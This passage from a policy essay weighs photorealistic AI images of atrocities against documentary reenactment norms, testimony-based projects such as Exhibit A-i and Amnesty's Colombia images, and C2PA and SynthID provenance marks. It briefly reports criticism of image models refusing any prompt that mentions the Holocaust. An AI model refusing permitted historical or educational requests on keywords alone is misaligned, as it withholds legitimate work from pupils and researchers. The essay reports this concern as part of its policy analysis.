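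The regulator's rule is much broader. Under Ofcom's *Section two* (2021), the harm and offence section of the British Broadcasting Code, factual programmes "must not materially mislead the audience". The section does not mention reconstructions. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) limits the rule to misleading material that causes or could cause harm or offence. A reenactment with the wrong uniforms would therefore probably not break the rule, but one that viewers mistook for real footage of a massacre might.

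The Code is stricter about simulated news, even in a drama. Broadcasters must leave "no reasonable possibility" that the audience will mistake it for actual news. This requirement is close to the deception draft of the atrocity rule, except that a broadcaster can meet it by presenting the scene differently.

In April 2023, the regulator Ofcom told broadcasters in *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming* that it was confident the existing rules would protect audiences from AI-generated material. It advised them to consider changing their checks but did not require a label. The German broadcaster DW was stricter that year. Its editor-in-chief at the time saw "no value in publishing photorealistic images generated by AI", according to DW Innovation's *The Visual AI Revolution That Isn't Yet*.

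In October 2025, Ofcom (2025) found that the BBC documentary *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone* had materially misled viewers by not disclosing that the narrator's father held a position in the Hamas-run administration. The BBC's own reviews had found a breach of its guidelines in July, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and Ofcom imposed a sanction in December (*Decision*, 2025). The case concerned a fact about a person, not a staged scene, but it shows that viewers can complain about a missing disclosure and that an outside body can then penalise the broadcaster.

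A disclosure can also be ineffective. In its guidance notes, Ofcom says of health claims that a single warning at the start or end of a long programme may not be enough, while one that scrolls across the screen throughout may lose its effect as viewers get used to it. A warning is also of little use if the programme strongly contradicts it. A small "AI-generated" label may be similarly ineffective on a picture that otherwise imitates a photograph from 1944.

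### The Archival Producers Alliance and generative AI

Archival producers find old photographs and footage for documentaries, check where they came from and arrange the rights. In the Archives in Context podcast interview *Rachel Antell and Stephanie Jenkins* (2026), Antell recalls how generated images entered that work. In early 2023 a production asked her and a colleague, Jennifer Petrucelli, for photographs of a woman from the early 1900s. They searched thoroughly and became confident that none existed. Then they saw what looked like a photograph of her in a cut of the film. The filmmakers had generated the image, which Antell and Petrucelli could not tell by looking, and had not decided whether to inform the audience.

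With Jenkins, the two producers founded the Archival Producers Alliance that year. According to Keogan, a journalist who covered its later work, it published its guidance on generative AI in September 2024. The French version, the Archival Producers Alliance's *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation de l'IA générative dans les documentaires*, sets out the advice in full. The group does not tell filmmakers to avoid photorealistic images. It strongly advises them to make any use of generative AI clear to the audience, and to take extra care in three cases:

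- when a real person appears to say or do something that they did not
- when AI creates or alters footage, photographs or sound of a real event or place
- when AI produces a realistic historical scene that never happened

Most generated pictures of atrocities would fall under the second or third.

The Archival Producers Alliance's guidance suggests telling the audience through captions, watermarks, narration, or a distinct frame or aspect ratio for the generated material. The group also warns against relying only on a notice at the beginning or end, because people often show extracts from films, for example in classrooms. In Howzell's *Archival Producers Alliance*, Antell explains that filmmakers did not want to put the words "generated by AI" across their pictures, so the group included subtler visual cues borrowed from the ways filmmakers already mark reenactments. This makes the guidance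 easier to follow, but most of the subtler cues are lost when someone copies a single frame.

The group is also concerned about changes to genuine photographs. If a filmmaker animates a still, viewers may believe that somebody at the event had a film camera. If a generator extends the edges of a picture to fill a wide screen, it may add people or buildings that were not there. The guidance exempts minor retouching and restoration, but it covers changes that could mislead viewers about what the source means.

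In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the group's founders compare generated images with reenactments. They think the two raise related questions, but consider generated images riskier because they are so quick and inexpensive to make. Jenkins told NBCU Academy that a traditional reenactment employs researchers, designers and actors, and that a filmmaker who replaces them with AI also loses their decisions. For example, a costume designer who doubts that a uniform is accurate can ask someone about it.

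The group recommends that production teams put a temporary watermark on generated material during editing and keep a cue sheet listing every generated item. The sheet records the prompt, software version, date, any reference material and where the item appears in the film. The final credits should name the tools and the person who used them.

The guidance seems to have changed little since. In the April 2026 podcast, Jenkins said the group had written it to stay the same as the technology developed, and that it still held up. Newer work covers how to apply it. *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2025) describes a tool kit for tracking and crediting generated material. The group also helped the Sundance Institute and the International Documentary Association add questions about AI to a funding application that many foundations share. The group cannot enforce its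 guidance, so a funder that asks for this information may have more influence than the guidance alone.

### The photographs in "What Jennifer Did"

The first widely reported dispute over such images came in April 2024, before the final guidance appeared. The Netflix documentary *What Jennifer Did* is about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian woman convicted over a 2010 attack on her parents. About 28 minutes in, a school friend describes her as bubbly, happy and confident while photographs of her smiling in a red dress appear. Tangermann, in *Netflix Uses Seemingly AI-Manipulated Images in True Crime Doc*, pointed out mangled hands, distorted background objects and a front tooth that was far too long. He concluded that somebody had generated or altered the pictures with AI.

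404 Media described the photographs as clearly AI-generated and noted that they contribute a lot to the story by contrasting with the quiet, shaken woman viewers see for most of the film. According to NBCU Academy, executive producer Jeremy Grimaldi denied that they were AI-generated, saying that the photographs were real, that the foreground was "exactly her", and that the filmmakers had changed the background to protect the person who supplied them. /Film's *A Netflix True Crime Doc Used Nightmarish AI Images Of The Killer* raised a third possibility, that somebody had run poor-quality photographs through an AI enhancer, which can leave the same kinds of errors.

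Grimaldi's explanation accounts for the background but not, on its own, for the hands and the tooth. Using an image enhancer would account for the hands and tooth, and would be consistent with his statement that the photographs are of her. The published pictures cannot establish whether one was used, but the original files could, as could a cue sheet of the kind the Archival Producers Alliance recommends.

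Even the most innocent explanation leaves a problem, because nobody had told viewers about any change. The documentary was also about a real criminal case, and the friend's description of Pan encouraged viewers to treat the photographs as evidence of her character. A short caption saying the filmmakers had altered the background would have prevented much of the suspicion. Instead, people who noticed the errors had reason to doubt the rest of the film.

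### The digital replica of Auschwitz

The Auschwitz Memorial, whose staff have repeatedly complained about fake photographs, also supports highly realistic reconstructions of the camp. It restricts filming on its grounds to documentaries, according to its *Picture from Auschwitz* (2025), so makers of feature films have had to build sets or film elsewhere. In May 2025, the Memorial launched a digital replica of the camp for these filmmakers at the Cannes film festival.

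Screen Global Production's *Auschwitz survivor welcomes launch of digital replica of camp for production* (2025) reports that the replica reproduces Auschwitz I, the original part of the complex, at full scale. The makers used spatial scanning and 18,000 high-resolution images of the site. According to Broadcast, actors can perform in front of LED walls that display the replica, so that they appear to be standing in the camp. Licence fees support the Memorial. Euronews (2025) reported that the Memorial's foundation was raising money to add Birkenau, where the SS did most of the killing, but in July 2026 this addition was still only planned.

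The first feature film to use the replica premiered in Munich that month. Auschwitz Memorial's *Block 10* (2026) describes the film as a drama about the women SS doctors subjected to sterilisation experiments. The production rebuilt the interiors and combined them with the digital exteriors. Maciej Żemojcin, who leads the technical work, said the team had checked the height of trees, worked out where their shadows would fall, and removed trees that had not yet grown at the time of the story.

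To get a licence, a production must submit its script to the Memorial's historians and accept their comments. The Memorial's spokesman, Bartosz Bartyzel, said this condition was meant to counter distortions of history and the use of Auschwitz merely as a film set. The main difference with a public image generator is that it lacks this review. Its output monitor may be unable to check whether a tree or a fence belongs at the site, and would have no information about the story the user planned to tell.

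The Memorial helps filmmakers to be more realistic than before, and in exchange it wants some control over the facts and over who uses the images. Its objection is therefore not to photorealism as such. Eva Umlauf, an Auschwitz survivor who attended the premiere, welcomed the realism because some people do not believe what happened there.

However, if somebody copies a frame from such a film, makes it black and white and gives it a false caption, historians will find it harder to expose than most fakes, because the buildings and even the shadows are accurate. They could still trace it to a known film with named actors. Baker sees a wider tension, which accuracy does not remove, between the public's demand for films about the Holocaust and the difficulty of representing it ethically.

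### Does the comparison support labels over a ban?

Documentary practice counts against a complete ban on photorealistic images. Broadcasters have long shown realistic reenactments of terrible events, and neither Ofcom nor the BBC treats realism alone as deception. A filmmaker who wants to extend a street in 1930s Kharkiv could hire a set painter or a visual-effects company to do it. If an image generator refused the same job, the filmmaker would face a stricter standard than a broadcaster would apply.

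But a film has a title, a broadcaster and usually several minutes in which viewers can work out what they are watching. Its makers can answer questions about a scene, as Grimaldi did, even if the answer is incomplete. Someone who finds a generated picture on Facebook has only the caption and the name of a page, and if the page belongs to a content farm, both may be invented.

This is partly a difference of degree, since people also take frames out of films, and some generated pictures stay in the lesson or museum they were made for. But reenactments are expensive enough to be relatively rare, and a copied frame can usually be traced to a film, whereas a generated picture may have no original to find.

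Disclosure in one film also doesn't protect other films. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2025) warned that if people stop trusting images, important documentaries could lose their claim to truth even when they contain no AI. A director who labels every generated scene is honest with the audience, but people may copy the scenes without the labels and add to the supply of convincing fakes.

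The comparison therefore supports different rules for different users. A company could allow photorealistic scenes for productions that show it their script, keep a cue sheet and take responsibility for disclosure. The Auschwitz Memorial has a similar arrangement for its replica. Small or independent filmmakers might find it harder to qualify than Netflix.

When users are anonymous, a company can rely only on signals that remain in the picture, such as Folman's drawings, Panh's clay figures, or a street in which everyone wears modern clothes. Narration, credits and a change to sepia can be adequate in a documentary, but the company can't rely on them here.

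## Pictures made from testimony where no photograph exists

Documentary makers can often put real footage beside a staged scene, but for many atrocities none exists because the perpetrators controlled who could bring a camera. The Nazis banned photographs of mass executions, and Stalin's government kept journalists out of the starving countryside. *From Where They Stood*, a documentary described by The Art Newspaper (2021), examines how camp prisoners might have obtained and hidden the cameras they used in secret. If people accept only photographs as pictures of an atrocity, the perpetrators' restrictions will continue to limit what later generations can see.

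The best argument for generating atrocity scenes is that they can show what a survivor remembers when no photograph exists. A generator can turn the survivor's description into a picture within minutes. In *Shall androids dream of genocides?*, Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023) suggest that generated material could be used in digital memorials where little other material exists, at a fraction of what an artist would cost, and could protect the privacy of victims and their relatives. Even Alkobi Fishman, who thinks labels do not make fake camp photographs acceptable, can imagine an educational project that turns written testimony into images, provided it is openly presented as illustration.

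### How a description becomes a picture

In *Holocaust survivors use AI imagery to keep stories alive*, Amichay (2023) reported for Reuters on 19 survivors in Israel who had made pictures with the charity Chasdei Naomi. As the survivors talked, Sol Leffler sat beside them and typed the main points into Midjourney. The generator returned four images, and the survivor chose one.

Raissa Gurewitsch, born in Belarus in 1941, held a blood-stained pink coat that she said her brother had been wearing when he died. Midjourney made four pictures of a small child in a pink coat, with the child's appearance generated by the model, and she picked the closest likeness. She was so young when her brother died that she may not have remembered his face, so it is unclear how she could have judged a likeness. A photograph of the coat would record something real, which none of the four pictures does.

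Ehudith Serchook escaped from Odesa in 1941, after her family turned back for a lost sandal and missed a ship. Bombs killed almost everyone aboard that ship. When she was shown four images of a smiling girl, she pointed to one and said, "About feelings, this one will suit." She was approving the mood, so her choice is little evidence of whether the girl, the clothes or the street were right.

Synthetic Memories, a project by the Barcelona studio Domestic Data Streamers, allows more correction. According to PetaPixel's *This ‘Photo’ Was Made From an 84-Year-Old Woman’s Memory* (2024), an interviewer and a prompt writer sit with the participant, who might say that a chair stood on the other side or that it was night, and they revise the picture until it "clicks". One participant, Maria, remembered standing on her balcony as a child and trying to see her father in the prison opposite, where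 Franco's government held him.

A witness can correct only some of what ends up in the picture:

| Detail | Where it comes from | Can the witness check it? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and who was there | Testimony | Yes, as far as memory allows |
| Things the interviewer asks about, such as the colour of a tent | Testimony, after a question | Often, but the witness may guess |
| Faces of guards or other prisoners | The model, then corrections | Roughly |
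| Background that the witness never noticed | The model | Rarely |
| Camera angle, lens and grain | The model or the designers | No, because there was no camera |

A photorealistic picture needs something in every row.

### Exhibit A-i

The most ambitious of these projects concerns Australia's detention of asylum seekers on Nauru and on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. Australia restricted visits by journalists and photographers, and detainees were not allowed to take photographs or videos (UTS, 2023). The law firm Maurice Blackburn had interviewed former detainees for more than 300 hours for a class action that it later had to abandon. The firm recalls in *Truth telling largest collection of offshore detention witness statements* that its clients did not want their stories to go unheard. Another reason to publish them was that Australian courts usually destroy their records after seven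 years, according to ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories*.

In April 2023 the firm released "Exhibit A-i", a collection of 32 witness statements with 134 generated images. Designers at the advertising agency Howatson+Company made first versions with Midjourney and licensed stock pictures, then revised them in workshops with the survivors. One image shows a boy with his lips sewn together in protest, and another shows a body in flames.

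The agency chose a photographic look. Its creative director, Gavin Chimes, told Martin (2023), in *Exhibit A-i*, that the team had consulted photojournalists so that the pictures would have "the same composition and quality as real photography". Chimes had been thinking of the photographs of the man in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square and the girl burned by napalm in Vietnam, and believed that words alone would not move people. The agency also showed the project to Australia's immigration minister. By the agency's count, the project received more than 300 pieces of coverage with a reach of over 340 million people. Reach counts the people who could have seen a story, so the figure doesn't measure how many did or whether anyone changed their mind.

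To make the images precise, participants had to describe painful details, including guards' facial expressions and moments of extreme violence, with a lawyer beside them and trauma specialists standing by. "Arina", who says she was sexually assaulted and who spent 15 months on Nauru, told ABA Journal that she had trouble sleeping during the process and sometimes could not breathe properly. She cried for two hours over the first rough versions, and saw that as a reason to publish the images with her story. A looser style might have required fewer painful details from her, though nobody tested this.

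The book and website made clear that AI had produced the images, but the images themselves were not marked as AI-generated. When the *Guardian* republished some of them within weeks of the launch, it identified them as AI-generated but also captioned them as "photographs" and put camera icons beneath them. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid considered this misleading, although the newspaper had not meant to deceive its readers.

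The makers increased the risk by uploading the images to Shutterstock's editorial site "to sit alongside photojournalism" (MARKETECH APAC). *How AI raises new as well as age-old questions about 'documentary' photography* (Havlin, 2023) reports that the jury of the D&AD design awards moved the project out of its documentary photography category because, in the jury president's view, it undermined the work of documentary photographers. The jury then shortlisted it as conceptual photography, partly because of the accompanying interviews and book, context that is mostly missing when the pictures appear in a stock library.

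Maurice Blackburn (2023) overstated the novelty of the result by calling it the first ever visual account of life in the offshore centres. Behrouz Boochani, a Kurdish journalist held on Manus, had secretly filmed there on a phone for the documentary *Chauka, Please Tell Us the Time* (2017). Another detainee, the Iranian Ali Dorani, drew cartoons of the camp under the name Eaten Fish and won an international award for them in 2016. Photographs were scarce, and many of the events in the statements had none, but people considering a generated image should first check what the witnesses recorded or drew themselves.

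### Amnesty International's pictures of Colombia

Amnesty had a weaker case for generating images, because photographers had taken thousands of pictures of the 2021 protests in Colombia. It wanted to avoid exposing protesters to reprisals, and it told Gizmodo that many abuses had happened in darkness after the security forces cut off the electricity. It consulted partner organisations in Colombia, but nobody reported that individual witnesses had shaped or approved the pictures.

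The dispute is useful for the proposed rule because Amnesty thought it had made illustrations. In a statement to Vice's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023), the organisation said it had never intended to create photorealistic images that people could mistake for real life. It listed what it had done to prevent this:

- It marked every image "illustrations produced by artificial intelligence".
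- It used vivid colours and "a more artistic style".
- It left in the generator's mistakes.

Critics still saw the images as badly made fake photographs. The stripes on a Colombian flag were in the wrong order, the officers' names were gibberish and some faces were warped. Leaving in mistakes is a poor way to show that an image is an illustration, because viewers may see carelessness and newer generators make fewer mistakes.

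Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights video network WITNESS, told Gizmodo that activists already had to prove their footage was genuine, and that smaller local groups would suffer most from the precedent. The artist Molly Crabapple, quoted by Pedestrian.TV, advised Amnesty to use either photojournalists' work or "actual illustrations". So at least one prominent critic objected to the photographic look and would have accepted a drawing.

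Amnesty removed the images within days. Its Americas director, Erika Guevara Rosas, said the criticism was distracting from support for the victims, according to Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*. PetaPixel's *‘It Devalues Photographers’* (2023) reports that the organisation also wanted to reflect on its use of AI. Katia Roux of Amnesty France called the decision to use AI images a mistake. She told the French outlet Tech&Co that Amnesty could have used real photographs and hidden people's faces, according to Belles and Gals' *It was a mistake*.

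### Would drawings have served as well?

| Project | Style | Disclosure | Witness's part | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasdei Naomi | Midjourney images, called both "photos" and "drawings" | Publicised as an AI project | Chose one of four | Public exhibition |
| Exhibit A-i | Imitation photojournalism | In the book and on the website, not on the images | Corrected images in workshops | Wide coverage, but a jury rejected it as documentary |
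| Synthetic Memories | Blurred and dreamlike | Explained to participants | Corrected images until satisfied | Participants often moved, one reviewer unsure |
| Amnesty | Photorealistic, with vivid colours and errors | Small line on each image | None reported | Withdrawn after criticism |

Amnesty would have lost the least by commissioning drawings. It had already described its pictures as illustrations, and drawings would also have kept police from identifying protesters by their faces. Chasdei Naomi wanted to preserve survivors' stories and raise money by selling the pictures, and neither aim requires images that look like photographs. Israel Hayom's *AI brings Holocaust survivors' memories to life in Knesset exhibition* (2024) describes a later display of Midjourney images at Israel's parliament. Drawings could have honoured the survivors just as well there.

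Synthetic Memories is harder to classify as photorealism or illustration. Its founder, Pau Garcia, prefers old models that produce flawed, indistinct pictures, because very realistic ones lead people to "focus on details that were not there". Garcia compares memories to dreams, in which a person knows there was a chair but not its colour. This reasoning resembles the case for illustration, but blur can also help a picture look archival. The World's *How AI is helping to recreate childhood memories* (2024) describes a participant, Gonzalez, who carries in her wallet what looks like a black-and-white photograph of herself as a girl in a field of flowers. The faces are distorted, but few people would look closely enough at a wallet-sized print to notice.

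The picture is harmless in her wallet, but both drafts of the atrocity rule would forbid a picture of a deportation made from memory in the same way. A watercolour could be just as vague without resembling an old print, but it might not have moved Gonzalez, who was affected partly because the girl looked so much like her.

Exhibit A-i has the strongest case for having needed photorealism, because its makers wanted front-page coverage and the attention of politicians, and drawings might have attracted less of both. But their success doesn't prove that photorealism was necessary, since the project also had 32 detailed statements, a museum exhibition and the novelty of AI images in early 2023. An agency repeating the project now would lack that novelty and face a more suspicious audience.

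Some more recent work relies less on photographs of the past. Google's *Exploring AI's creative potential in dementia care* describes an extension of Synthetic Memories in which a man called Edward refined a picture of himself hitchhiking in Spain, down to his leather jacket. In August 2026 Makhortykh called *Pedanterie – the Auschwitz Laundry*, from the Konrad Wolf Film University of Babelsberg, a promising artistic use of AI-generated historical material. The Argentine project IAbuelas uses photographs of parents who disappeared under the dictatorship to imagine the adult faces of their stolen children. TecScience describes it as a contribution to the search for roughly 300 grandchildren still unidentified.

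IAbuelas shows that a drawing is not always enough, because its portraits are meant to help people notice a possible resemblance to a living person. The portraits can prompt a search, but only a DNA test can confirm a match. Because they show present-day adults, the deception draft would permit them, though the style draft might not, since they are photorealistic.

### Invented detail and the witness's approval

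A survivor might approve a picture of a barrack after correcting the bunks and the position of the door, even though the model invented the faces, the ceiling height and the mud on the floor. Viewers cannot tell which details came from the survivor, and the approval makes all of them seem reliable. If the picture is used repeatedly in lessons and exhibitions, the invented details can become part of how people imagine the event.

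The survivor's own memory may change too. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), participants looked at images, did an unrelated task and then saw either the same images again or AI-altered versions. The altered versions significantly increased false memories. Videos generated from altered images had the strongest effect, with 2.05 times as many false memories as in the control group, and participants' confidence in those memories was 1.19 times as high. The size of the effect may not carry over to survivors, who are recalling important events from decades ago rather than pictures they saw minutes earlier.

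The result does support recording testimony before generating any images, as a precaution. Exhibit A-i used statements that lawyers had already collected for a court case. In Chasdei Naomi's sessions and in Synthetic Memories, people saw pictures while they were still remembering, so details the model generated could enter their account. This matters more for testimony that historians may use than for a keepsake.

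Models also tend to fill gaps with what is common in their training data. The photographer Sara Oscar, writing for UTS, tried to generate a family memory of a pregnant Thai woman at Bangkok airport in 1974 and got what Oscar calls a "statistical mean of racial stereotypes". STIRworld found many of the Synthetic Memories images interchangeable without their prompts. Garcia replies that the vagueness lets people complete the scene in their minds. This works for the person who remembers the scene, but a stranger can only complete it from other pictures.

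Defenders can answer that people have always accepted invented detail in drawings. Sophie Wright, director of the Fotografiska museum in New York, reminded Havlin that newspapers printed drawings of events before they could print photographs. English courts have banned photography and sketching since 1925, so court artists draw from memory outside, and no one expects them to get every detail right. David Olère, who survived the Sonderkommando at Birkenau, drew the gas chamber and the crematorium after the war, and he too must have invented or misremembered some details.

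The reply defeats the claim that any invention disqualifies a picture, but it is a weaker defence of generated pictures. Olère and the court artist were in the room, so even their mistakes come from someone who saw the event, and historians could compare Olère's drawings with the surviving building plans. Details that a model invents do not come from anyone who saw the event. The humanitarian communication specialist Jess Crombie offers a better defence in Havlin's article, arguing that a process in which former detainees make the editorial decisions may be more authentic than a few days' work by a visiting photographer. That is persuasive for the decisions the detainees made, but the model still filled in everything they left open.

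An artist can leave a guard's face blank if the witness does not remember it. An image generator could do the same, but only if someone asks for it, because generators add invented faces to charcoal sketches as readily as to photorealistic images. Choosing illustration therefore reduces the risk of a false record but does not prevent invented detail. A project could also publish the testimony beside the picture and list what the witness confirmed.

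Jumbert, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, questions more generally whether unreal images should be used to show something real, since viewers may learn to distrust them. Farid worries that other people could use the same method. Officials could generate a cleaner, calmer version of the camps on Nauru that would look as convincing as the survivors' version. Viewers would then have to compare the testimony, which they could have done without the pictures.

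### Could filtering make the Holocaust invisible?

Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden fears instead that companies block too much. In April 2025 she told Wise that many models refused prompts containing words such as "Hitler" or "Holocaust". She warned that "we risk making the Holocaust invisible" if AI becomes a main source of information while companies heavily censor the Holocaust but not other events.

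In 2025 Makhortykh and Victoria Vziatysheva, who studies how people interact with AI, surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Germany. Of these, 18.6% of the Americans and 12.7% of the Germans had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. The survey covered information in general, so it does not show how many of them wanted pictures.

Allowing illustrations addresses part of Richardson-Walden's warning. A pupil who asks for a picture of the Warsaw ghetto would get one, and the word "Holocaust" would no longer trigger a refusal by itself. But the change achieves little if a separate violence filter still removes the dead, or if checks wrongly refuse drawings that the policy allows.

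AI images that pass a company's filters may still leave out the worst of an atrocity. In *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025) examined 200 images of Russia's war against Ukraine from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Death, injury and the suffering of children and refugees were often missing. The filters may not be the only cause, because Laba and colleagues also cite research that found dead or wounded people in only 1–2% of images on Russian and Ukrainian news sites. For the Holocaust, a company could respond to a request by showing captioned photographs from an archive beside the illustration. This would make the Holocaust more visible than a drawing alone would, and would send people to the institutions that Makhortykh fears chatbots will bypass.

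### Which atrocities the rule should cover

Richardson-Walden's warning is also about unequal treatment. A company could enforce the rule most easily with a list of famous atrocities, since a model can recognise Auschwitz from a few words or a gate. Survivors of a listed atrocity could not then obtain a photorealistic picture of what they remember, while survivors of an unlisted one could. But victims of unlisted atrocities would have no protection against fake photographs of their suffering.

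The second problem is probably worse, because a little-known massacre may have no archive, memorial or expert that viewers could use to check a fake picture, whereas a historian who knows Auschwitz will sooner or later see a fake picture of it. Makhortykh and colleagues also ask whether a shortage of training data could distort how AI depicts some atrocities. The list would therefore leave out the events that may have the least training data and whose pictures are hardest for viewers to check.

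Companies would also have to decide which events belong on the list. Turkey rejects the term "genocide" for the killing of Armenians, and other governments would lobby to keep their own crimes off the list or to add their enemies'. The detention centres on Nauru and Manus, where at least 14 people died, would probably not qualify as a mass atrocity under any definition, although the arguments about Exhibit A-i are the same as those about images of mass atrocities.

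It would still be reasonable to start with the Holocaust, because most of the documented fakes depict it and a company may prefer a narrow rule that works to a broad one that fails. A rule could instead cover kinds of scene, such as mass killings, deportations, famines and prison camps, wherever they happened. This would be fairer and would need no official list, but it would lead to more mistakes, because a generator would have to classify a scene such as a crowd of thin people in a yard without knowing where it was set.

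## What provenance labels and watermarks can and cannot do

A company can mark every picture its generator makes, so it doesn't have to decide which atrocities to cover. It could then allow photorealistic pictures of a deportation or a famine and rely on the marks to stop people mistaking them for photographs from the time. It can put C2PA metadata in the file, an invisible watermark in the pixels or a visible symbol in the frame. OpenAI and Google already mark their images, but the marks help only if they reach the viewer.

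### How the marks work

C2PA metadata takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that maintains the standard. A picture gets its signed record in four steps, and anyone can check it in a fifth:

1. The generator's software writes a record of how the picture came about, including the name of the tool and the fact that AI made it.
2. The software calculates a hash from the image data. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the data.
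3. The company signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key.
4. The software attaches the signed record to the image file.
5. A checking program uses the company's public key to confirm the signature, then calculates the hash again. If the hashes differ, somebody has changed the picture since the company signed it.

An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the record can also show later changes. Root.cz's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, a Czech article for photographers, points out that a missing record does not prove fraud. A valid record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful either, and OpenAI warns that its public checker cannot confirm whether an image is accurate or presented in the right context.

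The record is easy to lose, because it is attached to the picture and is not part of it. An invisible watermark is in the pixels themselves. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google uses. An encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder examines pictures for that change. Google trains them to solve this problem:

minimise over f and g: E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

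In this formula, *x* is a picture, *f* is the encoder, *g* is the decoder, and *τ* is an everyday change such as compression. E is the average over many pictures and changes, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a watermark, and the second for finding one in an unmarked picture. The condition limits *d*, the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, to a small value *ε*. A larger *ε* would make the watermark easier to detect but also more visible.

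The watermark can also hold a short code. A version that Google offers to partners stores 136 bits, which is enough to identify the generator but not to describe the picture's history. The encoder works on finished pictures, so other companies can use it with their own generators.

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday change. They set the decoder to raise false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest changes. The decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of the changes varied at random, and 99.72% when every change was at its harshest. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, an archive that checked 100,000 genuine scans might get about 100 false alarms, though Google may use a different setting in its own services.

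Pictures with an archival look are harder to watermark. The paper calls black-and-white images a tricky case that other researchers usually ignore. Small changes are easier to see in pictures with few colours or little contrast, so the encoder has less room to hide a watermark. The test used everyday photographs, so its results may be too optimistic for a grainy picture of a camp.

Viewers can see a visible mark without using a checking tool. Google puts a small sparkle symbol on images from free accounts and its cheaper subscriptions. Its *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* explains that the company leaves the symbol off for subscribers to its top plan and in its developer tool because professionals want a clean picture. Chomnalez and Rubinson found that users could easily crop the symbol out, and many viewers may not know what it means. The words "AI-generated" across the middle of the frame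 would be clearer and harder to crop, but they would spoil the picture for most people with a good reason to want it.

### From the generator to an image search

Suppose someone with a free Gemini account generates a black-and-white picture of a camp roll call, takes a screenshot and posts the screenshot on social media. Someone else later finds a copy through an image search.

| Stage | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark | Visible sparkle | Platform's AI label |
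|---|---|---|---|---|
| File from the generator | Present | Present | Present | None yet |
| Screenshot | Lost | Probably detectable | Present unless cropped | None yet |
| Social media post | Lost | Probably detectable | Present unless cropped | Only if the platform detects a signal or the user adds one |
| Copy found by image search | Lost | Probably detectable, unless the copy is very small or heavily altered | Possibly too small to notice | Usually left behind with the post |

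The metadata would probably have disappeared even without the screenshot. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded generated files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026 and downloaded them again. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still detect their own companies' signals. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded file.

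By the last stage, the invisible watermark may be the only mark left, and it helps only a person who is already suspicious. That person has to know that a checker exists, choose the right one and save the picture. Google's checker is in the Gemini app, while OpenAI's covers only files that OpenAI's tools have processed. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies. It found detectors from six and fooled all but one of them.

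An image search can even make the fake more convincing, because it may return a dozen copies of the roll call with the same caption, which look like independent confirmation. In The Jerusalem Post, Ebbrecht-Hartmann warns that synthetic images could become new reference points for history. A search company could reduce this danger by checking every picture for watermarks and showing the result beside it. Google has also explored storing a compact description of each generated image, so that it could recognise a copy by its similarity to the original. But storage is expensive, and false matches become more common as the database grows.

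People can also remove marks deliberately. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They also discuss forgery, which means adding a watermark to a picture the generator did not make. A forged watermark on a genuine photograph from Auschwitz would give a denier apparent technical proof that it was fake. One defence is to accept a watermark only if the picture also matches an image in the company's database of generated images.

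Lightly edited photographs raise a similar problem without any forgery. If a family asks ChatGPT to repair a scratched portrait, the repaired file will probably carry OpenAI's marks. Anyone who takes those marks to mean the portrait is fake will be wrong, because a camera recorded the person in it.

### How often a label appears

According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding C2PA metadata to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024, and later to those from the image generator it added to ChatGPT in 2025. In April 2026 it announced an unnamed invisible watermark for ChatGPT Images 2.0. In May it adopted SynthID for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service, and opened the public checker.

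Google announced its SynthID watermark in August 2023, and by October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The EU's AI Act now requires machine-readable marks on the output of AI generators, so other companies have a legal reason to mark theirs too.

Platforms have been slower to show this information to users. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with generated images and videos on five platforms, and only 169 (33%) received a correct label. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues then tried ten generators in September.

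| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

Labelling has probably improved, although the two audits used different generators and the second was small. In the second, platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Neither audit covered Facebook, where most of the documented camp fakes have appeared, but Meta had labelled only 34% of Possin's posts from the summer.

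Labelling also depended on the combination of generator and platform. All four platforms in the September audit labelled the Gemini files. Instagram and X labelled the ChatGPT image, but TikTok did not. In March, IPTC, a standards body for the news media, noted that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had marked them in a different metadata field.

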